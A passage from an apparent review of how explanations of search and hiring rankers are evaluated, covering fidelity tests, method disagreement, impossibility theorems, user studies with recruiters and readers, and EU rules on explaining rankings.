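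High fidelity therefore doesn't prove that an explanation credits the right features. When Pliatsika and colleagues explained scores, average fidelity on their datasets was 0.94 to 0.98 for LIME, 0.97 to 1.00 for SHAP and 1.00 for their own method. But exact Shapley values always add up to an item's score minus the average score, even if a bug swaps the values for grades and essay, so a test that uses only the total can't detect the swap. Low fidelity can still reveal a bad approximation. An older method based on feature weights reached 0.85 on CS Rankings but only 0.14 to 0.64 on the other datasets.

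### Rankers with a known answer

Checking whether an explanation matches what a ranker computes requires a ranker whose workings are already known. Rahnama and Bütepage used decision trees for this in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a document's features, and each result determines the next test. A document's path through the tree shows which features the tree used.

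They trained two rankers on MQ2008, a single tree four questions deep and a LambdaMART ranker with three trees. They took two "true" explanations from each path through the trees. The first credits a feature with the change in predicted relevance that its question caused. In their worked example, the first question raised the prediction from 0.375 to 0.606, so its feature gets 0.231. The second counts how often each feature appears on the path. For 1,963 test documents, they compared both with the explanations from EXS and LIRME, the two adaptations of LIME for search.

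EXS did slightly better on the single tree, where its average rank correlation with the first kind of true explanation was 0.30. The table shows its average similarity to each kind of true explanation on LambdaMART. AUC here measures how well an explanation separates the five most important features from the rest, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Truth used | LIRME | EXS |
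|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Change in prediction | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Rank correlation | Frequency on path | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| AUC | Change in prediction | 0.567 | 0.576 |
| AUC | Frequency on path | 0.582 | 0.595 |
| Euclidean similarity | Change in prediction | 0.819 | 0.743 |
| Euclidean similarity | Frequency on path | 0.750 | 0.730 |

Rahnama and Bütepage conclude that EXS suits the single tree and LIRME suits LambdaMART. The conclusion about LambdaMART is doubtful. They write that LIRME did better on every measure, but EXS was slightly ahead on AUC, and LIRME's lead in rank correlation was tiny compared with the variation between documents. The standard deviation of the correlation was about 0.16, larger than the averages, so the correlation was probably negative for some documents.

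Both methods did poorly, but the measures overstate how poorly they did on the single tree. A path of four questions involves at most four of the 46 features, so at least 42 tie at zero. An explanation that ranked those four perfectly but gave each of the others a different small weight would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.49. The AUC test has a similar flaw, because at least one of the five "most important" features was never on the path. When Rahnama and Bütepage asked for only the most important feature, both methods often did well.

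This excuse is weaker for LambdaMART, since its three trees can use more features between them. But its NDCG was only 0.066, which is very poor, so findings about it may not apply to good rankers.

The path itself may also be the wrong standard for these methods. Suppose a tree checks an applicant's grades first, then the SAT if the grades are good and the essay if they are not. Dia has good grades, so the tree never uses Dia's essay, and the essay is not on the path. EXS and LIRME work from copies of the file with several features altered at once. In the copies where the grades are no longer good, the essay decides the score, so either method could reasonably give it some weight. That weight would reflect how the tree scores similar applicants, even though the essay played no part in Dia's own score. Some of the measured "error" may therefore come from comparing the path for one applicant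 with the tree's behaviour across similar applicants.

Tests on classifiers suggest that model complexity is not the only reason explanations can be inaccurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME and SHAP with the known contributions in logistic regression. LIME was more accurate on average, but the accuracy of both methods varied widely between datasets, and even between the same model's predictions on a single dataset. The model's complexity can't explain this, because logistic regression is only a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid.

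Heuss and colleagues wrote the hiring formula for their talent-search test, so this ranker's workings are also known. Knowing the formula isn't enough to determine how important each feature was for a particular list, so they compared the explanations with their own rough expectations. Those expectations are sensible, but they already assume that importance means influence on the order of the whole list, which is what RankingSHAP measures.

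### Same ranking, different reasons

Nobody has a complete, true explanation of a neural ranker's output to compare other explanations with, but researchers can check whether different methods agree. Saha and colleagues used four methods to explain how the neural ranker TCT-ColBERT ordered passages for the query "what is the daily life of thai people". Each method looks for words that let a simple ranker imitate the neural one. The table shows shortened words in full.

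| Method | Words found |
|---|---|
| BFS | thai, sanuk, temper, everyday, life |
| Greedy | sanuk, chat, friend, thing, together, happen, everyday, thai, life, fun |
| Lyu and Anand's three simple rankers | buddhist, thailand, 85,000, anger, life, daily, monk, people, what |
| Singh and Anand's single simple ranker | thai, 6.00, people, life, µà, put, though, do, vast, friend |

Only "life" appears in all four lists. For a second query, "causes of stroke?", no word does.

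Saha and colleagues write that all four approximated the ranking well. If so, this is the same problem as with the essay and the SAT, but with real search results. The approximations may be looser than that, though. Saha and colleagues also repeated published experiments on five other neural rankers, measuring overlap with the original rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top results. BFS scored 0.38 to 0.42, below the published 0.49 to 0.52, and Greedy scored 0.20 to 0.25.

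They also object that words like "6.00" and "vast" aren't intuitive. That is a fair complaint about the explanations' usefulness, but it is weak evidence about whether they match what the ranker computes. A neural ranker may well respond to something odd, and an explanation that listed only sensible words would hide that.

A method can also give different explanations for nearly identical passages. Saha and colleagues slightly reworded a passage about Thai life, for example changing "several persons" to "multiple persons". Only three of the ten words in EXS's explanation remained, and "important" went from counting for the passage to counting against it. This is only one example, and EXS works from randomly altered copies of a document, so some of the change might have appeared without any rewording. Running EXS twice on the original passage would show how much its explanations vary by chance.

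Explanation methods also disagree about classifiers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared methods by whether they picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Its results suggest that disagreement may grow as models become more complex. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) applied LIME and SHAP to a model that predicts people's incomes. LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP tended to rank race and occupation higher. Someone checking that model for discrimination could reach a different conclusion with each method.

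*TRIVEA* (2023), which presents a visual tool for explaining rankers, compared LIME with a method that varies one feature at a time and records the effect. For some rankers, the two methods agreed more when the predicted rank was close to the correct one. If that holds generally, they disagree most about badly ranked items, the ones people have particular reason to ask about.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For Dia's place above Eli, subtraction attributes +0.4 points of the 0.2-point lead to grades, RankingSHAP attributes +1.17 of a total of 1 to them, and the counterfactual explanation is that Eli needs half a grade point more. All three correctly describe the college's formula. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* similarly points out that one method may look for features that are necessary for an outcome, while another looks for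 features that are sufficient for it.

If two explanation methods are meant to estimate the same quantity but disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is only modest evidence that they are right, because methods that delete words in the same way can make the same mistakes.

### Scoring a method by its own definition

If such disagreements are settled by choosing one quantity as the truth and seeing which method comes closest to it, the result depends heavily on who chose the quantity. Heuss and colleagues, for example, scored RankingSHAP against a longer computation of its own Shapley values. They advise some caution about the results, mainly because even the longer computation is approximate, but a more exact one would still test RankingSHAP against the quantity it is designed to estimate.

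The sensitivity test that Pliatsika and colleagues used has a less obvious version of the problem. They compared pairs of similar departments in CS Rankings and checked whether the distance between two explanations reflected the difference in rank. Only methods that divide the rank among the features gave the pattern they wanted, partly because of arithmetic. If two departments are 20 places apart, the totals of their rank attributions must differ by about 20. With four areas, the straight-line distance between the two explanations is then at least 20 / √4 = 10. Score attributions don't have this constraint, and in the crowded lower part of the table they should be nearly identical, because the scores are. When Pliatsika and colleagues compared the explanations against differences in score instead, the score version of their method did well.

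Chowdhury and colleagues avoided the most direct form of circularity because RankSHAP divides NDCG among the features, while they tested it with Kendall's tau. The two measures are still closely related when the relevance labels come from the ranker's own scores. Rebuilding the ranker's order also shows only that an explanation can reproduce the ranking, not that it matches what the ranker computes.

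Scoring a method against the quantity it estimates can show whether it uses enough samples. To find out which method best answers a user's question, researchers need a common task that none of the methods defines. For example, they could set aside a hundred document edits, use each explanation to predict which edits would put B above A, and then run the ranker on all hundred to check the predictions. RewardExplainer's rewrite tests come close to this.

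### What the impossibility theorems prove

There are also mathematical limits on what an attribution can predict. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its baseline average, as Shapley's efficiency axiom requires.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

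SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model scores answers only by length. The score is 2 at 100 words, rises to a peak of 4 at 250, and falls to 3 at 300. Answer A has 300 words and answer B has 100. With B as the baseline, completeness forces the attribution for length to be 3 − 2 = +1. But making A longer would lower its score, and making it slightly shorter would raise it. A second model's score might rise steadily from 2 at 100 words to 3 at 300, and keep rising if A were longer. Its attribution would also be +1, so someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model produced it.

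Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any attribution. Choose any number for a feature's attribution and any way for the model to behave near the input as that feature changes. Some model has both. It follows that if a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether, say, raising a feature would help or hurt, then in the worst case

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where the two terms are the shares of "help" and "hurt" cases that the user gets right. Tossing a coin also achieves 1.

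The theorem assumes that the baseline includes feature values outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the models are flexible enough to change slope between that range and the baseline. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Weighted sums don't, because their slope is the same everywhere, so the college can safely use its attributions to predict the effect of a better essay.

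A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined more typical ones. In a very simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, to test whether attributions could be used to tell which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behavior near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

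### Do they apply to differences between two scores?

Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss rankings, but their argument also applies to explanations of pairs. The pair method with scores is linear, and it is complete because its contributions add up to s(A) − s(B). Using B as the baseline meets their first assumption whenever A and B differ on a feature by more than the change in question, as they do in the length example.

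The assumption fails if A and B have the same value for a feature, but this doesn't help, because the pair method then gives the feature zero even though raising its value could still close the gap. For example, a better SAT mark would close Fay's gap with Dia.

Subtracting two separate attributions doesn't solve the problem either. In an additive ranker, this gives the difference in height between two points on a feature's curve, which doesn't determine the slope at either point. A generalised additive model is safer only because its developers can show the reader the whole curve.

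The theorems undermine advice based on attributions, like that given to Texas A&M, because an attribution can correctly account for the difference between two actual items and still be useless for predicting the effect of changing one of them. They do not show that these attributions are wrong as answers to "why A above B?" In the length example, A's one-point lead does come from length.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about changes by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In their example with ten features, detecting a small effect at least 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs, assuming the output can't change faster than a known rate. Checking a single proposed change takes only one run, which is an advantage of counterfactual explanations.

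### A theorem about retraining

A newer impossibility theorem concerns a different problem, listing a model's features in order of overall importance. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no such list can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and rank every feature. They checked the proof by computer in the Lean language.

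If two features carry nearly the same information, a model may rely mostly on the first after one training run and mostly on the second after another run with a different random seed. Any fixed ranking of the two features must then be wrong about one of the models, unless it ranks them as tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability. Averaging the attributions over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but interchangeable features are tied in the average.

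This theorem matters less for "why A above B?", because that question is normally about the ranker in use. If last year's hiring tool relied on grades and this year's relies on test scores, two different explanations can both be right. An explanation averaged over 25 retrained versions might describe none of them. Explanations that change between versions are a problem for someone who reads them as facts about applicants, or for an auditor who checks one version of a tool and approves the next.

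### Checking explanations from the inside

The most direct test of whether an attribution matches how a neural ranker works would compare it with the effects of interventions inside the same model. MiniLM would be a good subject, because Lu and colleagues located a number inside it that acts as a word's importance. If LIRME attributes more of a page's score to "snowfall" than to any other word, lowering that number for "snowfall" should reduce the score more than lowering it for other words. A researcher could repeat this for every word, rank the words by how much the score drops, and compare that ranking with LIRME's.

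Even in this test, a difference between the two orders could mean either that the attribution is wrong or that MiniLM has a second way to use the word. Vast and colleagues' results suggest that cross-encoders have such backup routes.

### When behaviour is enough

Defenders of outside explanations can reply that they only claim to describe how a ranker behaves, not its mechanism. Saha and colleagues describe explanations built from simple rankers this way: the neural ranker behaves as if it were finding the matches that the simple ranker explicitly checks for. On this view, the explanation can be sound even though the neural ranker contains no list of words to match.

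The reply is good for many purposes. Eli wants to know what would have led to a higher place. That takes accurate predictions for the changes Eli could actually make, and it doesn't matter whether the college's program averages grades and SAT first. The same goes for a website owner deciding what to add to a page. Prediction is often enough for an auditor too. To find out whether a hiring tool responds to an applicant's stated age, the auditor can change the age on many applications, leave everything else alone and count how often the order changes.

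If all we know is that an explanation reproduces the ranking, we can use it only to describe the list. For example, a college could say that this year's interviewees had better essays than most of the other applicants, but not that their essays got them the interviews.

The defence fails when people rely on the explanation for inputs unlike any they have tested. A user would gain nothing more from knowing the mechanism if the explanation predicted the order for every possible input, but nobody can test them all. A ranker that behaves as if it were matching topics on ordinary web pages may do something quite different with pages written to deceive it. Knowing the mechanism gives some grounds for predicting whether a ranker's behaviour on tested inputs will continue on new ones.

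An explanation that only imitates a model's rankings also fails as a guide to repairs inside the model. Lu and colleagues, for example, edited how MiniLM represents offensive words. They could not have learned what to edit from a list of words that imitates MiniLM's rankings, however accurately.

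## Do the explanations help the people who use them?

An explanation can match the ranker perfectly and still not help the reader, who may misunderstand it or need to know something else. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people much less than they have tested whether explanations match the ranker, and mostly in small studies.

### Who is asking

Pliatsika and colleagues name three tasks that explanations of rankings should support: auditing a ranking, helping people improve their place in it, and designing a better ranker. Most people who look at a ranking have a fourth task, choosing something from it. The question "Why is A above B?" means something different for each task.

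| Person asking | What they need to find out | Sign that the explanation helped |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the list, such as an applicant | Whether the ranker used correct information about them, and what would have changed the result | They notice errors in their file and know what to contest |
| Someone choosing from the list, such as a recruiter | Whether to accept the order of these two items | They accept good rankings and overrule bad ones |
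| Auditor | Whether a forbidden feature affects the order, over many pairs | They detect a bias that researchers planted |
| Developer | Which part of the ranker to change | The repair also works on new pairs |

People also prefer different formats. *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2023) found that job candidates wanted short texts, while hiring managers wanted graphs. Recruiters wanted longer texts, which gave them talking points for convincing both sides of a match. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) describes interviews with six people in which company representatives also preferred text at first. It attributes their greater interest in charts to their experience with charts at work.

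The recruiters' preference shows the risk of judging explanations by what people like. A text full of talking points is useful for persuading someone even if it doesn't describe why the ranker chose that candidate.

### Guessing the order from word attributions

Chowdhury and colleagues tested RankSHAP, which divides a list's quality among its words, on 30 people. Each participant saw ten sets of five short passages that BERT had ranked for a search query. A bar chart with each set showed word attributions from one of five methods, chosen at random. Participants didn't see the query. They had to put the passages in order and guess the query, and a language model rated how close each guess was, from 0 to 1.

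Five passages form ten pairs, so each tau can also be written as a number of pairs in the right order.

| Attributions shown | Tau with BERT's order | Pairs in the right order | Similarity of guessed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 6.2 | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.43 | 7.2 | 0.48 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.47 | 7.4 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 7.6 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 7.8 | 0.69 |

RankSHAP beat its strongest competitor, RankingSHAP, by about 8% at ordering passages, or a fifth of a pair per list. Each method had only about 60 lists, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Chowdhury and colleagues report the lead over the strongest competitor as 19.1%, but that is the lead over Rank-LIME. For guessing the query, they report a lead of at least 30.9%, but the lead over RankingSHAP in their table is 19%.

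The gap between real and random attributions is much larger, so the real attributions probably did help. But they may have helped mostly by revealing the query. A search ranker responds strongly to the query's words, so these words tend to get large attributions. Someone who can guess the query from them can then read the passages and put them in order. A list of the query's words might have worked just as well. People who use a search engine already know their query, so they may gain much less from the attributions.

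The study also had no group without attributions. Random bars could mislead people, in which case comparing against them exaggerates how much the real ones helped.

Even a large improvement on this task wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful, because readers can reproduce most of a ranking from a wrong explanation, such as "the college ranks by essay".

### Two charts side by side

Pliatsika and colleagues asked people directly about pairs of departments in CS Rankings. All 13 participants were academics or research staff, and nine were doctoral students or postdocs in computer science. Seven saw charts that divided each department's rank among the four research areas, and six saw charts that divided its score. For each of three pairs, they had to select every area that helped the first department outrank the second and every area that hurt it.

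The rank group answered 57% of these questions correctly, and the score group 36%. People in both groups were often confident in wrong answers. On the first question about the first pair, one of the seven people in the rank group was right and nobody in the score group was, but average confidence was 4.3 out of 5 in the rank group and 4.7 in the score group.

Both groups saw a separate chart for each department, drawn to the same scale, and had to compare the bars themselves. The study therefore didn't test the method that mixes the features of two departments, which Pliatsika and colleagues designed to explain why one item ranks above another. The results do suggest that leaving readers to compare two score or rank explanations is risky, even when the readers are computer scientists. Readers could easily select the areas with the longest bars for the first department without checking whether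 the second department's bars were just as long. Areas where both bars are long are shared causes, which Lipton's condition excludes. Giving some people a single chart of the differences would show whether this is the problem.

The evidence that rank explanations work better than score explanations is weak. The rank group answered 73% of all 22 questions correctly, and the score group 67%. But the score group did better on questions about trends across several departments, with 54% correct against 43%. With six or seven people in each group, one or two unusually careful readers could produce such differences.

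The score group also expressed more distrust of the ranking. Pliatsika and colleagues count this in favour of rank explanations, but the distrust may have been justified. One participant was troubled that departments with scores such as 1.05 and 1.08 were hard to tell apart, and scores that close are a good reason to doubt that the order means much.

### Real reasons and invented ones

The largest test in everyday use ran for 14 days at Blendle, the Dutch news service. Ter Hoeve and colleagues studied users who received a personal selection of articles. Half saw reasons based on LISTEN, a method that finds the features that most change an article's place in the ranking. The other half saw the service's existing reasons, such as "Because you often read about" a given topic, which came from comparing the article with the user's habits and did not necessarily reflect how it was ranked.

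Readers opened an article within two minutes of seeing a reason 11.6% of the time with LISTEN and 12.1% of the time with the existing reasons, and none of the differences between the groups was significant. Ter Hoeve and colleagues welcomed this result because they wanted to introduce faithful reasons without changing what people read.

The results are less encouraging about whether readers will notice when a reason is wrong. Readers had no way to check, and most had little interest. The number of reasons they looked at was only about 3.5% of the number of articles they read. The published comparison also has no group without reasons, so it can't show whether either kind of reason helped.

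### Recruiters who liked what they misread

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, ran a much larger study of hiring, with 410 human-resources managers in Germany. They copied a dashboard from a vendor's advertising. It ranked applicants without explanation and gave the first one an A, even though that person matched the required skills less well than those below. Each manager judged this version first, then saw a second one that added either the important features, a counterfactual, or a general description of the ranking criteria.

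The managers rated both versions for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. They also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Guessing would give 1.67 correct answers on average. The table shows the averages without and with the explanation, grouped by how much the managers said they knew about AI. An asterisk marks a significant change in correct answers.

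| Explanation added | Rating | Correct answers, low knowledge | Medium knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 3.10 → 3.31 | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactual | 2.81 → 3.10 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.85 → 3.11 | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

All three explanations made people like the dashboard more, but only one clearly improved anyone's understanding. The description of the criteria did worst, lowering the number of correct answers in every group. The managers liked the explanations even though the dashboards were mock-ups, apparently with no working ranker for the explanations to describe accurately.

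The one large improvement was among high-knowledge managers who saw important features, and some of it may be a return to normal. Kalff and Simbeck point out that these managers had started well below the other high-knowledge groups. But they also finished with the highest score in the table, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so tiredness could explain some of the drop in performance. But it would have affected all three groups alike, and the managers who saw important features did not get worse overall. The poor result for counterfactuals is also weak evidence of how well they would serve rejected applicants, because the five statements were only about the list as it stood.

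### Following the ranker when it is wrong

An explanation helps a recruiter if it leads to better choices. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures this by over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong decisions that people accept, and under-reliance, the share of its correct decisions that they reject. If a ranker puts the worse applicant first in 20 pairs and a recruiter agrees in 12 of them, over-reliance is 60%. An explanation that merely makes people trust the ranker more would lower under-reliance but raise over-reliance.

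In that study, analyses written by a language model didn't significantly change either number, and they didn't make people's decisions more accurate. None of the ranking studies above measured over-reliance.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports, more worryingly, that people who saw the AI's reasoning made less use of information that only they had. In the experiment, 752 people studied ten past hiring decisions and then decided whether to hire new candidates. They made a first decision alone and a final one after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. In the second phase, the researchers gave participants an extra rating of each candidate and told them that the AI didn't have it. The task was designed so that people with this rating would be more accurate than the AI.

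A recruiter who has met both applicants is in a similar position. A fluent explanation of why A ranks above B covers only the information the ranker had, and it may lead the recruiter to give the interview less weight. The experiment was about single candidates, so the effect on pairs still needs testing.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, argues that explanations from language models need checking against the source evidence, because a plausible reason can be wrong. A recruiter who checks an explanation against both CVs would catch false claims about the applicants, but would not catch a true claim that played no part in the ranking.

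The same review recommends that a hiring tool make a recommendation only when the evidence separates the candidates well enough. Otherwise it should ask for a missing fact, show a tie or leave the decision to a person. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a similar prototype that orders candidates by expected rank, taking uncertainty into account, and lists the most uncertain ones in a separate table. For many neighbouring pairs, the most useful answer to "why A above B?" may be that the ranker has hardly any basis for placing A higher.

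### What European law requires

Two EU laws require online services to explain their rankings in general terms, whether or not the explanations help the people who receive them. Regulation 2019/1150 protects businesses that sell through platforms or depend on search engines. Its Article 5 requires these services to publish the main parameters that determine ranking and to address their relative importance. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, so a business relying on it should check what still applies. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers recommender systems on online platforms. Platforms must state in their terms and conditions the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing them.

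Neither law requires a comparison of two items. A hotel owner who asks a booking site why a rival ranks higher can expect to learn that price and reviews count most, but not which of them put the rival ahead. "Relative importance" is also ambiguous, since a feature's weight can differ greatly from its influence on the ranking. Regulation 2019/1150 also lets services keep secret their algorithms and information that would make search results easy to manipulate.

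The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further for individuals by letting people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the leading case, in which a customer couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

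A simple model that only imitates a ranker's output describes a different procedure, so it probably doesn't meet this standard on its own. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough either, because few people could understand it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

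A credit score doesn't depend on who else applies, so the Court had no need to discuss comparisons with other people. Explaining what would have changed a ranking requires using at least one other person's score. The judgment may therefore require an indirect comparison when an automated decision depends on rank, but it doesn't give applicants a right to choose whom they are compared with.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers high-risk uses such as hiring and university admissions. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation using the AI for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that, unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, the article also applies when a person makes the decision using the AI's output. It doesn't mention comparisons either, but an employer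 could hardly describe the main elements of choosing one applicant over another without saying something about how they differed.

The law should be clearer about when this right takes effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk hiring and admissions systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still shows the general starting date as 2 August 2026, so Article 86, read literally, already applies.

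The postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so an employer could argue that no system is high-risk yet. The European Union also exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer's existing hiring tool could therefore remain outside Article 86 for years.

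### Explaining Eli's place without revealing Dia's file

A full comparison can disclose another person's data. Suppose the college has published its formula and tells Eli that Dia's lead consists of +0.4 for grades, −0.4 for the SAT and +0.2 for the essay. Eli can divide each number by its weight to find that Dia's marks are one higher for grades, one lower for the SAT and one higher for the essay, then use his own marks to work out Dia's whole file.

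If the formula is secret but Eli and Dia have compared their marks, they can work out the weights from the same three numbers. An exact explanation of a pair can therefore reveal personal data to someone who knows the formula, and a trade secret to someone who knows both files. The features of web pages and products are mostly public, so only the trade secret is at risk there.

A company can't avoid explaining its decision by claiming a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company must inform an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The Court's judgment requires the same procedure for other people's personal data.

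Some explanations disclose less from the start. If the college says that one more essay point would have tied Eli with the next applicant up, Eli can work out Dia's total of 4.4 but not the separate marks. The college could also compare an applicant with a group. The four interviewees average 4.25 for grades, 4.75 for the SAT and 4.25 for the essay. Kat, who has 5, 4 and 2, can see that the essay was the main weakness and took 0.45 points off the total compared with the interviewees' average essay mark. Such a small group gives limited protection, because any three interviewees could pool their marks and calculate the fourth's.

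Comparing Kat with a group average also gives the wrong main reason if Kat wants to know why Eli in particular got the interview. Kat trails Eli by only 0.2 points, and the largest difference in Eli's favour is the SAT, which counts for 0.4, against 0.2 for the essay. An auditor could examine both files in confidence and confirm that the college had followed its formula, but Kat would have to trust the auditor.
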